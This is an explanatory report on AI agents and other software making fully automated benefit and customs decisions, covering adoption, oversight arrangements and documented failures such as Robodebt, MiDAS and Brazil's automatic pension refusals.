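# Fully automated benefit and customs decisions by AI agents: risks, testing, monitoring and appeal

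## What a fully automated public decision is, and where AI agents now make them

A fully automated public decision is a binding decision about a person or a consignment of goods that takes effect without an official deciding the individual case. Public authorities have used ordinary software to make such decisions for decades, and AI agents are a newer way to make them. An AI agent plans and takes steps towards a goal, using tools such as databases and forms. It is built on a language model, which is software that has learned from very large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. Several governments want agents to handle cases from application to decision, but there are few published examples of agents that do so.

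An administrative decision applies general law to one case and changes somebody's legal position. A letter refusing housing benefit does this, because it binds the claimant until the office or a court alters it, while a letter explaining the benefit's rules leaves the claimant's legal position unchanged. Officials also do a lot of work around each decision, such as logging forms, answering questions and drafting letters. Most of the AI systems now running in government do this surrounding work, so the distinction matters when reading claims about them.

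A benefit office decides whether a person qualifies for a payment, how much to pay and from what date. Later it may continue the payment, cut it, stop it or claim it back. It first has to establish facts such as who lives in the household, what they earn and whether an illness prevents work. Some of those facts are in government registers, and others are only in a payslip or a doctor's letter. The office makes a wrongful refusal when it denies, cuts or reclaims a benefit the person is entitled to, and a wrongful award when it pays a benefit the person is not entitled to. Complaints are a poor guide to how often an office overpays because, unlike refused claimants, people who receive too much usually have no reason to complain, at least until the office asks for the money back.

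A customs authority decides what a consignment is, what its importer owes and whether it may enter the country. The importer, or a broker acting for it, files a declaration with the goods' value, origin and HS code. This code classifies the goods under the international Harmonized System, to which each country adds its own digits, and determines the duty and controls that apply. The authority accepts or corrects these entries, checks whether the goods need a licence, and then releases the consignment, inspects it or holds it. It can err by letting through goods it should have stopped (a wrongful release) or stopping goods it should have let through (a wrongful hold). A benefit claim can take weeks, but a customs decision often has to be made within hours because the goods are waiting in a port.

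### Three generations of automation

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz et al., 2026) sorts the systems called AI in government into five classes, according to what each allows officials and citizens to do. For benefit claims and customs declarations, these classes reduce to three generations: coded rules, statistical risk scores, and agents built on language models.

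A rules engine is ordinary software that applies coded legal rules and always gives the same output for the same input. The benefit platforms of Florida, Texas and California work this way, and according to Rystrøm and colleagues, their failures typically came from rules that were coded wrongly or that distorted the policy. Even a correctly coded rule can do harm. For example, a rule that refuses a benefit after six months of continuous unemployment looks neutral but may disadvantage women who took maternity leave. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised unlawful welfare debts by averaging people's annual income, also needed only coded rules. Experts can at least read a rule and find the fault, although thousands of interacting rules can be too complex even for them.

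Statistical risk scores come from models that have learned patterns in past cases. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, a formula whose weights an auditor can inspect. Other models, such as deep neural networks, are hard to inspect, even for experts. Both kinds produce a number, and someone still has to choose the score above which an office investigates a claimant or an inspector opens a container. Models trained on past cases also tend to reproduce past inequalities.

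An AI agent is built on a general-purpose model, usually one that a company has trained outside the public agency's control. The agency steers the model with instructions in plain language. On its own, the model only answers questions. New York City's MyCity chatbot, for example, wrongly suggested to business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, but it did not decide anyone's case. The model becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools and let it work in a loop, in which it checks the state of the case, takes a step, checks the result and chooses the next step.

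Older generations of these systems remain in use alongside newer ones. An AI agent handling a benefit claim may use a rules engine to compute the amount and check a risk score before asking for more documents. An agency that says it "uses AI" for benefits could therefore mean a rules engine, a risk score, an AI agent, or all three together, and the faults to look for differ in each case.

### When one agent handles the whole case

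In *Where should governments start with agentic AI*, Ommundsen, who heads digital inclusion at the World Economic Forum, describes a hypothetical housing-benefit claim that arrives at nine on a Sunday evening. By Monday morning, an AI system has verified the documents, obtained eligibility assessments from three agencies and approved the application without any employee logging in.

In an older system, a clerk reads the claimant's payslip and enters the income, and a rules engine does the calculation. An AI agent reads the payslip itself and must decide whether the figure covers a month or four weeks. It also checks the tax register and, if the income there is different, must choose between the two figures or write to the claimant. Then it applies the criteria, records the outcome and issues the notice. The legal test may be as rigid as before, but the agent makes much of the judgement earlier,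 when it reads documents and chooses what to look up, and no programmer wrote rules for those steps.

Full automation also removes handovers between staff. When one clerk enters the data, another assesses the claim and a third sends the letter, each has some chance of noticing that a weekly wage was recorded as monthly. These handovers are slow and nobody designed them as a safeguard, but they do catch errors. A single agent that misreads the wage carries the error into the calculation and the notice, unless its designers build in a check that does not depend on the same reading.

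In the notice, a rules engine can print the rule it applied, but a language model generates an explanation. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that this explanation may not reflect the actual basis of the decision, and that its fluency makes people more inclined to believe it. A claimant may therefore contest a reason that did not determine the outcome.

An agency can check a risk score by comparing outputs with known results, but with an agent it must also watch the process and be able to intervene while it runs. That includes seeing which records the agent opened and what it did when two of them conflicted. Rystrøm and colleagues add that no existing evaluation accurately measures how well agents perform administrative tasks, and that agents' abilities are uneven in ways that are hard to predict. An agent that can handle an intricate tenancy agreement may still get a simple date wrong.

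### A person deciding, a person supervising, no person

The World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026), written with the consulting and technology company Capgemini, uses two common terms for human involvement. "Human-in-the-loop" means people take part directly in key decisions, and "human-on-the-loop" means people supervise the system and can step in when needed. In a third arrangement, the system decides alone, and an official sees the case only if somebody appeals.

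For the person affected, the important distinction is between the first arrangement and the other two. A supervisor who watches a dashboard of ten thousand claims has not decided any of them. Those decisions are fully automated, however attentive the supervisor is. An agency can truthfully describe the system as "under human oversight", but that description tells the person very little about how their own case was decided.

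A decision can also be automated in practice when a person formally makes it. Suppose an official must approve each of an agent's recommendations and has forty seconds for each. The official probably decides little, because of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. A fair test is whether the official sees the evidence and not only the recommendation, and whether rejecting recommendations is a normal part of the job.

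### The case for automating

Human administration does not set a very high standard for automation to beat. Delay causes harm even when the decision is correct. A claimant who waits two months for a decision goes without the money for that time, and fruit held at customs may rot before it is released. The German digital ministry told the World Economic Forum that reviews of large infrastructure permits sometimes take longer than the construction itself. Agencies are also running short of staff. Germany's Federal Employment Agency, which pays unemployment benefit, expects about 35% of its workforce to retire or leave by 2032. Unless claims fall at the same rate, it will have to simplify the rules, automate or let the queue grow.

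Officials are also inconsistent. Two of them can read the same medical report and reach opposite conclusions, and claimants can't choose which one handles their case. Software can treat like cases alike, and auditors can check its logs to see whether it did. This argument is strongest for a rules engine, which is consistent by design. A language model may respond differently to two applications that differ only in wording, so an agent's consistency has to be measured. If the rule or the interpretation is wrong, a consistent system repeats the error for everyone in the same position.

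Unlike earlier software, AI agents can work with the letters, scans and free-text accounts that people send. They can also gather evidence across agencies, so claimants do not have to submit the same certificate to each one. People who give up on a benefit because the forms are too difficult stand to gain most. But Rystrøm and colleagues point out that making it easier to apply could also sharply increase the number of applications and overwhelm the offices that agents were supposed to relieve.

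Measured results would settle much of this argument, but few governments have them. The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) found that only 10 of 36 member countries reported measuring what their AI systems achieve, in financial or other terms.

### How far adoption has gone

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, also provides the broadest adoption figures. Of the 36 members surveyed, 35 use AI in at least one area of government. Between the 2023 and 2025 editions of the survey, the share using it in public services rose from 67% to 75%, and the share using it for internal processes rose from 70% to 86%. These figures count countries, so a state with one chatbot on its tax portal counts the same as one that automates half its benefit claims. The 2025 figures cover 2023 and 2024, before most work on agents began, and leave out Germany and the United States, which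 did not take part.

According to the OECD, about 64% of its members use generative AI, which includes language models. The most common use, in 20 of 36 countries, is to help public servants with drafting, search and similar tasks. Thirteen countries use it to support the design and delivery of public services, mostly at the stage of ideas and prototypes. The OECD describes governments as cautious, preferring to assist human work rather than fully automate decisions. Only 14 of the 36 countries require a risk assessment before deployment and only 11 audit systems afterwards, though systems that make decisions would need both controls.

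There are even fewer true AI agents. Capgemini surveyed 350 public bodies and found that 90% plan to "explore or deploy" agentic AI within two or three years, but exploring it need not mean putting a system into use. Even Capgemini's *GovTech* page, which markets the company's services to governments, says that governments have not yet applied the technology at scale. Rystrøm and colleagues describe such systems in government as "still in their infancy".

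The World Economic Forum describes four public-sector deployments that show how far the automation of public decisions currently goes. Ukraine's Diia.AI comes closest to a fully automated public act. A citizen asks for an income certificate in ordinary language and receives the official document within minutes. Diia.AI issued more than 7,000 certificates between its launch in September 2025 and the Forum's report in April 2026. A certificate has legal uses, but issuing one mostly means retrieving a recorded fact, and the model has no direct access to personal data. The German digital ministry's system for construction permits reads applications, matches them to the relevant law and drafts decisions under human oversight. In the United Arab Emirates, an agent for federal employees resolves over 80% of questions about personnel rules by itself; its operators deliberately started in an area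 where it would have little to decide. Germany's Federal Employment Agency, one of Europe's largest benefit administrations, chose to pilot an agent on software work rather than claims. The agent turns requests from the agency's software teams into work tickets, saving perhaps 150 hours a month.

In *Governing with agentic AI* (September 2026), the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government says it aims to work out what governing with such systems should look like in practice. Its members come from governments with different legal traditions, but they say they agree that agents could bring real value and that capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements needed to keep them safe. The group uses the OECD's definition of agentic AI as several co-ordinated agents that pursue complex objectives over extended periods with little supervision. That is broader than a single agent processing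 a single claim, and it adds the problem of tracing an error from one agent to another.

### The plan of the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has set the most ambitious official target. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that AI agents would take over 50% of government sectors, services and operations within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making" (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*). The government plans to introduce the agents in phases and continuously assess performance and impact. It will also judge ministers and directors general on how quickly they adopt the new standards, an incentive that could conflict with careful testing.

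Progress since then has been largely preparation. In May the project team was still identifying requirements and mechanisms (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*). *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026), on the technology site Paktechstan, reports that four federal agents started that month, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support, but does not describe what they may decide. In August more than 100 officials attended a workshop that opened the project's strategic track (ANI, *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*, 2026). In October the emirate of Dubai started its own programme to assess hundreds of possible uses across 33 public bodies (The National, *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services*, 2026).

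On 25 November the federal cabinet approved a strategy and a shared technical platform, FedAI, and two days later the government named 17 partners. The targets listed in Gokulan (2026), *UAE's next AI leap*, are to train 80,000 federal employees, cut the time government operations take by at least half, improve the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90%, and keep at least 90% of agentic systems inside secure government infrastructure. The accuracy target means little without a baseline, and Gokulan does not report how many services have already been converted. A public assistant called Mira is due from March 2027. Faisal also mentions an "Agent Control Tower" that AI systems and human reviewers are to audit continuously.

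Legal safeguards followed on 8 December 2026, when the government issued a federal decree-law on AI in federal bodies. It lets those bodies use AI in making decisions without each statute having to be amended, and it keeps responsibility with the competent authority. *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* (Al Amir, 2026) reports that AI systems may analyse and recommend but may not exercise discretionary powers, which leave the authority a choice. Federal bodies must classify each system's risks before and during use. They must also tell people when AI played a substantive part in preparing a decision with legal consequences. Existing rights to object and appeal still apply.

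It is unclear how much full automation this permits. Al Amir describes human oversight in proportion to a system's risks and autonomy. That seems to allow an agent to decide cases in which the law leaves no choice, such as a payment at a fixed rate, while a person only supervises. The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026) gives a stricter account, in which AI-generated decisions need human review. If that means reviewing every case, the decree-law rules out fully automated decisions in federal bodies, and the 50% target applies only to tools that support human decisions. The cabinet has yet to issue the general regulations that should settle this.

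### Why benefit calculation ranks 12th and eligibility 61st

A government that wants to know where to start can consult the ranking in the World Economic Forum and Capgemini study, which appeared in the same month as the Emirati plan. It covers 70 government functions, and its formula is short:

readiness = potential − complexity

Experts scored each function from 1 to 4 on nine criteria. Potential is the average of three: whether a machine can do the work, whether the work needs an agent, and its volume or importance. Complexity is the average of a score for practical obstacles (data, technical integration, staff resistance) and a score for risk (ethical threat, severity of errors, privacy). Four functions that bear on a benefit claim scored as follows.

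| Function | Potential | Practical obstacles | Risk | Readiness | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document validation | 3.33 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 7 |
| Benefit calculation | 3.33 | 1.33 | 2.33 | 1.50 | 12 |
| Fraud detection | 3.67 | 1.67 | 3.00 | 1.33 | 13 |
| Eligibility assessment | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.67 | −0.17 | 61 |

Calculation and eligibility differ little in potential, and four fifths of the gap between them comes from complexity. Calculation starts once facts such as household size, rent and income are settled. Eligibility decisions have to settle the facts first. Deciding whether two people live together as a couple, or whether a back injury prevents work, requires evidence scattered across several agencies and often judgement. Eligibility also shares the highest risk score of all 70 functions, and a mistake about it can remove a household's whole income.

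An agent that takes a claim from application to payment has to do both jobs, and if it has the wrong details about the household, the decision is wrong even when the calculation is correct. The 12th place therefore does not support automating the whole claim. It may not even support using an agent for the calculation, since a rules engine can do that and gives the same answer every time. Customs clearance is not among the 70 functions.

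The scores are expert estimates of typical conditions around the world. They contain no measured error rates, and the World Economic Forum tells governments to rescore each function with local knowledge. Capgemini sells systems of this kind, as do Salesforce, ServiceNow and Scale AI, which contributed use cases. These commercial interests don't make the estimates wrong, and eligibility's low rank of 61st suggests the ranking wasn't written to sell systems, but they are a reason to check the arithmetic. The method subtracts risk from potential, so a high potential can offset a high risk. This is how fraud detection, with a risk score of 3.00, ranks one place below benefit calculation. The main finding, that half of all functions show medium or high readiness, depends on a cut-off of 1.00. Eight functions score exactly 1.00, and a slightly higher cut-off would reduce the number with medium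 or high readiness from 35 to 27 of 70.

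## How earlier automated benefit systems failed

The risk scores in that ranking are estimates, but the failures of earlier automated benefit systems are on record. Courts, auditors and ombudsmen in four countries have examined six of these systems in some detail. The Dutch tax administration used a risk score and the other five systems ran mainly on coded rules, so none of the six was an AI agent. Their failures are still relevant to agents because most of the faults lay in the legal rule, the form or the procedure around the software, and would remain if an agent replaced the software.

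### Robodebt and the averaged year

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for undeclared earnings by comparing the income that people on benefits had reported to Centrelink, the benefit agency, with their annual income in tax records. Where the two differed, the system spread the annual figure evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the gap between that average and the reported income, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains. But entitlement depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, which can't be worked out from an annual total.

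Take a person who earns 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, loses the job, and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefit with no income. The person reports zero for those fortnights, correctly. Suppose that recipients may earn 150 dollars a fortnight without losing anything (the free area), and that each further dollar cuts the payment by 60 cents (the taper). Both numbers are illustrative. Averaging then produces this:

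- assumed income per fortnight: 26,000 ÷ 26 = 1,000 dollars
- supposed overpayment per fortnight: 0.60 × (1,000 − 150) = 510 dollars
- supposed debt: 13 × 510 = 6,630 dollars

The person owes nothing. Averaging yearly income across fortnights works for somebody whose income hardly varies. For most other recipients, it tends to overstate their income in the fortnights when they claim benefit, because they claim when they have little or no work.

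The Australian government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on income averaging, according to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment on a class action settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The government had claimed at least A$1.763 billion in such debts from about 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,000 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 people, partly through private debt collectors.

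The scheme ran for about four years. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the Australian financial regulator's overview of the official inquiry, it covered payments from the 2010–11 financial year onward, and the government did not stop raising debts based on averaging alone until November 2019. Recipients did much to expose the fault by contesting their debts before a tribunal and then in the Federal Court. A royal commission later reconstructed how the scheme came about. Its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

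### MiDAS and what the 93% refers to

Michigan made a similar mistake with unemployment benefits. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency let the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decide by itself whether claimants had committed fraud. Bridge Michigan reports that the system was built to run without human oversight.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, and the state had reviewed only some of them when it arrived at the 93% error rate for which the system is best known, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) shows that this rate comes from more than 20,000 cases that the computer had decided alone, which the agency reviewed in 2016. In roughly 28,000 other cases, the computer had raised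 the suspicion but staff had some involvement. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%.

Another reported rate, 92%, comes from the state auditor. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) explains that it refers to appeals, only 8% of which ended with the fraud finding upheld. All three rates are shares of accusations, so they don't measure how often MiDAS got an ordinary claim wrong or how much real fraud it missed.

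According to Bridge Michigan, the system flagged 40,000 people with valid claims. The agency's own figures suggest a lower total of about 33,000 wrongful accusations, with roughly 20,000 made by the computer alone and about 13,000 made with staff involvement, if the 47.5% error rate held for all 28,000 cases of that kind. The totals may differ because one counts people and the other counts cases, and because the agency had not finished its review.

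Staff review may explain some of the drop in wrong fraud accusations from 93% to 47.5%. But cases were not randomly assigned to review, so the ones that reached staff may have been different to begin with. Nearly half of the accusations were still wrong after staff review, so the check was not very reliable.

The most common error was again averaging, this time over a quarter of the year. It accounted for 72% of the reversals in the group with staff involvement. Employers report wages by the quarter, while unemployment benefit depends on weekly earnings. Somebody who earns 1,300 dollars a week for four weeks and is then out of work for nine has earned 5,200 dollars in the quarter. Spread over 13 weeks, that is 400 dollars a week, so the claimant appears to have hidden 400 dollars in each of the nine weeks on benefit. Michigan based findings of fraud on this kind of false inference, which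 Robodebt had used to claim debts.

### A risk score and full recovery in the Netherlands

In the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, officials made the decisions, but software selected the claims they examined. From 2013 the tax administration, which also pays childcare benefit, used a statistical model to score claims for the risk of errors, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the country's data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The model gave no reason for a high score, so officials began their examinations suspicious of a claim without knowing why it had been flagged.

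A high score led to losses only when the tax administration acted on it, and the heaviest losses came from how it reclaimed allowances. It read the law as requiring it to reclaim the whole allowance when a parent could not account for a small part of the costs. A parent who had received 10,000 euros and failed to pay 100 euros of the required parental contribution could therefore owe the full 10,000 euros. The Council of State, the highest administrative court for such cases, accepted this reading for years and abandoned it in October 2019.

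Tens of thousands of parents suffered in the affair, though the model did not select all of them. Investigators also targeted whole groups of parents because they used a childcare agency suspected of fraud. Parents' lawyers, journalists, two members of parliament and the National Ombudsman exposed the practice. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month.

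The biased risk score and the full-recovery rule each made the other more harmful. With a proportionate rule, people would still have been checked unfairly, but the corrections would have been modest. Full recovery would have ruined people even without the score, but those without a Dutch passport would have been less overrepresented among them.

### Care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how much help disabled people would get at home. For about 17 years, nurses had assessed each person and set the weekly hours at their discretion, commonly up to 56, according to a summary of the litigation by Midpage (2017). In January 2016, the state's Department of Human Services replaced that discretion with a method called Resource Utilization Groups. Software sorted people into tiers using a standard assessment, and each tier came with a fixed number of hours. Nurses could no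 longer add hours for people they thought needed more.

The programme served about 8,800 people. Those who sued alleged that the switch had cut their care hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. That figure covers only the plaintiffs, so it is weak evidence of how the average participant fared. For a person who cannot dress or wash without help, a cut of that size can mean hours alone in bed. The litigation also exposed coding errors, including in how the software treated cerebral palsy.

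Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represents people on low incomes, brought the case. In 2017 the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against the new method. In May 2018 a county judge barred the department from using the algorithm because the department had not given the public adequate notice of the change. A week later he again ordered the department to stop, and to explain why he should not hold it in contempt, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018). By then the algorithm had been in use for more than two years. The judge ruled only on how the state had adopted the algorithm, not on whether the tiers were fair.

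### "Must" becomes "may": automatic cancellations in Australia

A later Australian failure affected far fewer people than Robodebt, but its causes are unusually well documented. The software complied with the law until parliament changed one word of the legislation.

Australian job seekers on income support must meet requirements such as attending appointments and applying for work. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, a scheme of demerits and penalties, people who repeatedly fail to meet them enter a penalty zone, where a third failure can end the payment. Until April 2022, the law required cancellation if the person had no reasonable excuse. An official at Services Australia, which pays the benefit, decided whether the excuse was reasonable and recorded the result. If it was not, the computer then cancelled the payment.

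In April 2022 an amendment replaced "must" with "may", so someone now had to consider whether cancelling a payment was right in each case. The person might, for example, have missed a morning appointment and come in that afternoon. But nobody changed the software or the instructions to staff. After an official recorded that the person had no excuse, the payment still stopped at once.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the cancellation of 964 people's payments between April 2022 and July 2024 was contrary to law. Some of them might have lost their payment anyway if an official had weighed their circumstances, but the count does not show how many. A human took part in each case but decided only whether the recipient's excuse was acceptable.

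The mistake happened because the employment department's policy team assumed that its lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording would do. Later checks could not catch it. The department tested the software against its own business rules, and the ombudsman found no assurance that anyone had tested it against the statute. In its quality checks, Services Australia looked for decisions without a legal basis but assumed that the automated ones had one.

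External lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, while advising the department (DEWR) on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice. It had a draft of that advice in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July. Another 45 people then lost their payments automatically under a neighbouring provision that the pause did not cover. In a June 2025 review, the consultancy Deloitte could give no assurance about decisions from the system as a whole. DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* promises to remove automated decision-making during 2026 wherever the law requires it.

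### Brazil's automatic refusals

Of the six systems, the one at Brazil's national social security institute, INSS, comes closest to the full automation that governments now want from agents. INSS began automating decisions with old-age pensions in September 2017. The software tags each claim with attributes, such as a missing entry in a register, and combines these with the claimant's answers on the online form and the types of document attached. Each known combination is a "scenario", which determines whether the software sends the claim on for calculation, asks for more evidence or refuses the claim. INSS has since added machine learning to find groups of similar claims that suit automatic treatment, but the scenarios work like coded rules.

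CGU's *Relatório de Avaliação* (2023), an audit by Brazil's federal comptroller, found that automatic refusals rose from 204,275 in 2021 to 869,558 in 2022 across the five benefits examined. The refusal rate rose from 41% to 65% among automatic decisions and fell from 53% to 50% among decisions by staff. INSS may have moved hopeless claims from staff to the software, so these figures don't prove that the software was refusing claims wrongly. The auditors therefore examined each ground for refusal.

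Maternity pay was the clearest case. The form asked whether there had been an "afastamento" (absence or departure) from paid work from the start of the leave. The law requires only a temporary absence, but a woman who expected to return to her job could easily think the question was about leaving for good and answer no. From August 2022, the software refused claims with that answer without any further check. Refusals on this ground rose from 1–2% of the monthly total for the benefit to 21.7% within a few months. The software issued 51,883 of them in 2022, and appeals on this ground rose from 259 to 5,181.

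Staff had refused fewer than a thousand claims a month for this reason, probably because it is hard to prove that someone kept working. The comptroller notes that a single ambiguous question had replaced that proof.

INSS's own auditors returned to the subject in *Automação da análise dos requerimentos de benefícios* (2026). In the first half of 2025, the institute automatically decided 543,419 claims for six kinds of benefit and refused 280,231 of them. The auditors examined 261 refusals of social insurance benefits. In 110 of these, or 42%, the refusal was based on an answer that conflicted with the claimant's own attachments or with government records. These claims should have gone to an official, led to a request for evidence or, in some cases, been approved, though not all 110 claimants were necessarily entitled. The auditors sampled between 35 and 60 claims from each of five benefits,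 so the 42% can't be applied directly to all 280,231 refusals.

In one case, a representative applied for a death pension for an 11-year-old. The form asked "What is your relationship with the deceased?" and whether "you" had a disability. The representative answered about themselves, as an adult child without a disability, and the software refused the claim. According to the auditors, the software would have processed such a claim correctly only if the representative had answered untruthfully. Another form recorded a one-year-old as legally emancipated.

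The software also checked whether a document was present but did not read it. Claimants who ticked "no documents" and then attached proof of a partnership were refused, and some received a letter stating that the documents did not prove the partnership. An AI agent that reads attachments might have caught both the contradiction and the child's age. This is one of the few failures here that better software could have prevented, though a clearer form would have cost less.

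### Causes that recur

Most of the code in these cases did what somebody had asked for. Robodebt divided annual income by 26 because officials wanted it to, and the Targeted Compliance Framework software kept applying a provision that parliament had replaced. The Dutch demand for full recovery came from an interpretation of the law that officials could have applied without software. Except for Arkansas's coding faults, checking the code against its specification would have found no errors. A more capable system does not protect against this kind of failure, because an AI agent instructed to average annual income will do so and write a fluent explanation of the result.

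These systems also moved the burden of proof to the claimant. An agency that wants money back ordinarily has to prove that it overpaid. Robodebt sent people a discrepancy and left them to disprove it, in effect shifting the onus from Centrelink to recipients, according to the Law Society Journal. Because the scheme reached back to 2010–11, that could mean finding payslips from a casual job years earlier. Some people could not respond at all because of disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. In Michigan, the state auditor found that notices in 2014 were so poor that accused people could not appeal in time. INSS put a milder burden on pension claimants, who have to find gaps in their own contribution records and fill them in on screen. If they miss one, the software may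 refuse the claim or award too little.

Requiring people to answer an accusation also distorts the agency's own information. If the agency treats silence as confirmation, a system that accuses people who can't answer will look accurate.

Several agencies also failed to work out what a new rule would do before they applied it. The federal comptroller found that INSS had started automatic decisions without planning or analysing the risks. Testing the maternity question on the previous year's claims, and phoning a few dozen women who had answered no, would very likely have revealed the misunderstanding. Arkansas had used the same standard assessment since 2013 to determine who was eligible, so it should have been able to calculate whose hours would fall, and by how much, before it sent the first letter. An even simpler check for Robodebt, using a few hundred old cases with payslips on file,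 would have shown how far averaged income differed from actual fortnightly income.

Agencies received warnings but tended to treat them as isolated complaints. The tribunal that hears benefit appeals rejected income averaging in many decisions while Robodebt continued to issue debts. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, almost three years before the scheme stopped. InnovationAus reports that the judge in the class action found the flaw should have been obvious to the senior officials and the minister responsible, since many recipients have casual or intermittent work.

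Services Australia raised the right question about the Targeted Compliance Framework before the bill reached parliament. In April 2021 it asked the employment department what removing the word "must" would mean, and said a meeting on this and other points was "critically important". The department replied that it intended no change to existing processes, and Services Australia raised nothing further. Parliament had also ordered the department to adopt a set of digital protections for job seekers, covering fairness, transparency and similar matters, but more than three years later the department had not done so.

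Brazil's comptroller criticised the maternity question in 2023. By 2025 INSS had reworded it, but its auditors still found two women whom the software had refused for answering no, although the records showed that both had stopped work. One got the benefit after reapplying, and the other was ineligible for an unrelated reason.

### How much of the harm came from automation

Defenders of automation can answer that officials also make mistakes, and that policy did most of this damage. Both points have evidence behind them.

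Brazil's federal audit court found that 13.2% of refusals by staff in 2023 were wrongful, compared with 10.94% of automatic refusals between January and May 2024, according to a Folhapress report in Anota Manaus. The court's rapporteur considered both rates above the acceptable limit. Correio da Manhã (2025) wrongly adds them up to 24%, even though they are shares of two different groups.

On these figures the software did slightly better than the staff, but the comparison favours the software because INSS gives it simpler claims and leaves complicated ones to officials. The officials also work under productivity targets, which many of them blame for poor decisions. The court found that a further 28.64% of the automatic refusals had inconsistencies that could have made them wrong. If more than about 8% of those were wrong, the software's error rate would exceed the 13.2% found for staff.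 Even so, going back to manual decisions would be unlikely to make errors rare.

Rates also don't show how errors cluster. A claimant misjudged by one official may get a more careful one on a second application, but a wrong scenario produces the same refusal every time. In the INSS sample, all 15 claimants who later won their benefit by reapplying got it from a human decision.

Arkansas offers the strongest support for the argument about policy. The federal agency that oversees Medicaid, the health programme that paid for the care, had approved the new arrangement on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. When the court barred the algorithm, the agency refused to let the state go back to nurses' discretion, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. A paper table of tiers and hours could have produced many of the same cuts.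 People also chose the Dutch recovery rule, and judges upheld it.

Robodebt automated a bad rule that officials already used, income averaging, and so made it easy to apply to everyone. Officials had previously used it relatively seldom and usually with the recipient's agreement. If they had still had to open each file, see the gaps in the employment record and write to the employer, they could not have raised debts against 433,000 people, and some would have noticed that the method made no sense. The royal commission, as quoted by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, found that automation at the outset, by "removing the human element", was a key factor in the harm.

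Automated systems can apply a correction just as quickly, once somebody orders it. In 2022 INSS automatically refused 120,220 claims for disability assistance because a record appeared to show that the claimant was in work. Such records often lack an end date for old jobs, and the institute also counted informal work that people had declared in a welfare register. On 30 December 2022 the government ruled that such a declaration alone could not justify a refusal. Refusals on this ground fell from a monthly average of about 10,000 in 2022 to 112 in January 2023, of which 28 were automatic. The people refused in 2022 had to apply again, appeal or go to court.

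## Deciding which decisions may be made without a person

Robodebt raised debts without a legal basis, and Australia's compliance software kept cancelling payments after parliament had required a person to consider each case. In both schemes, a lawyer could have prevented much of the harm by checking the system against the statute early enough. An agency that wants to decide cases without an official has four questions to answer, in order. If the answer to the first is no, there is no point in asking the rest.

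1. Does a law let the agency decide without an official?
2. Does the law leave a choice about the outcome, or do the facts need weighing?
3. Can the agency undo a mistake, and how much harm does the mistake do in the meantime?
4. What must the agency assess, and who must approve the system, before it starts?

### Legal permission

Statutes usually give the power to decide to a minister, an agency or an official, not to a computer. In 2014 the Australian tax office sent a taxpayer named Pintarich a computer-generated letter saying that a lump sum, which included estimated interest, would clear his debt. He paid, and the office later demanded more interest. In 2018 the Federal Court held by a majority that the letter was not a decision, because no person had reached a conclusion about the interest. Without a law that covers automation, a claimant could lose an award because no person had decided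 to grant it.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that a system can perform well and still lack authority in the eyes of the people it governs, so the rules for consequential AI should come from institutions those people already recognise. This argument concerns what people accept, and a statute that nobody has heard of may not win much acceptance. But a court can at least use the statute to identify whose decision it is reviewing.

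Australian social security law has for years let the head of the department use computer programs to make any decision under it, and treats the result as that official's own decision. This clause was in force throughout Robodebt, so a permission this broad does not protect people from a bad rule. The royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation, with plain-language explanations, business rules open to expert scrutiny and a body to audit automated decisions. The government agreed in November 2023 and began consulting on a framework a year later. A framework that only adds transparency would leave the broad permission in place.

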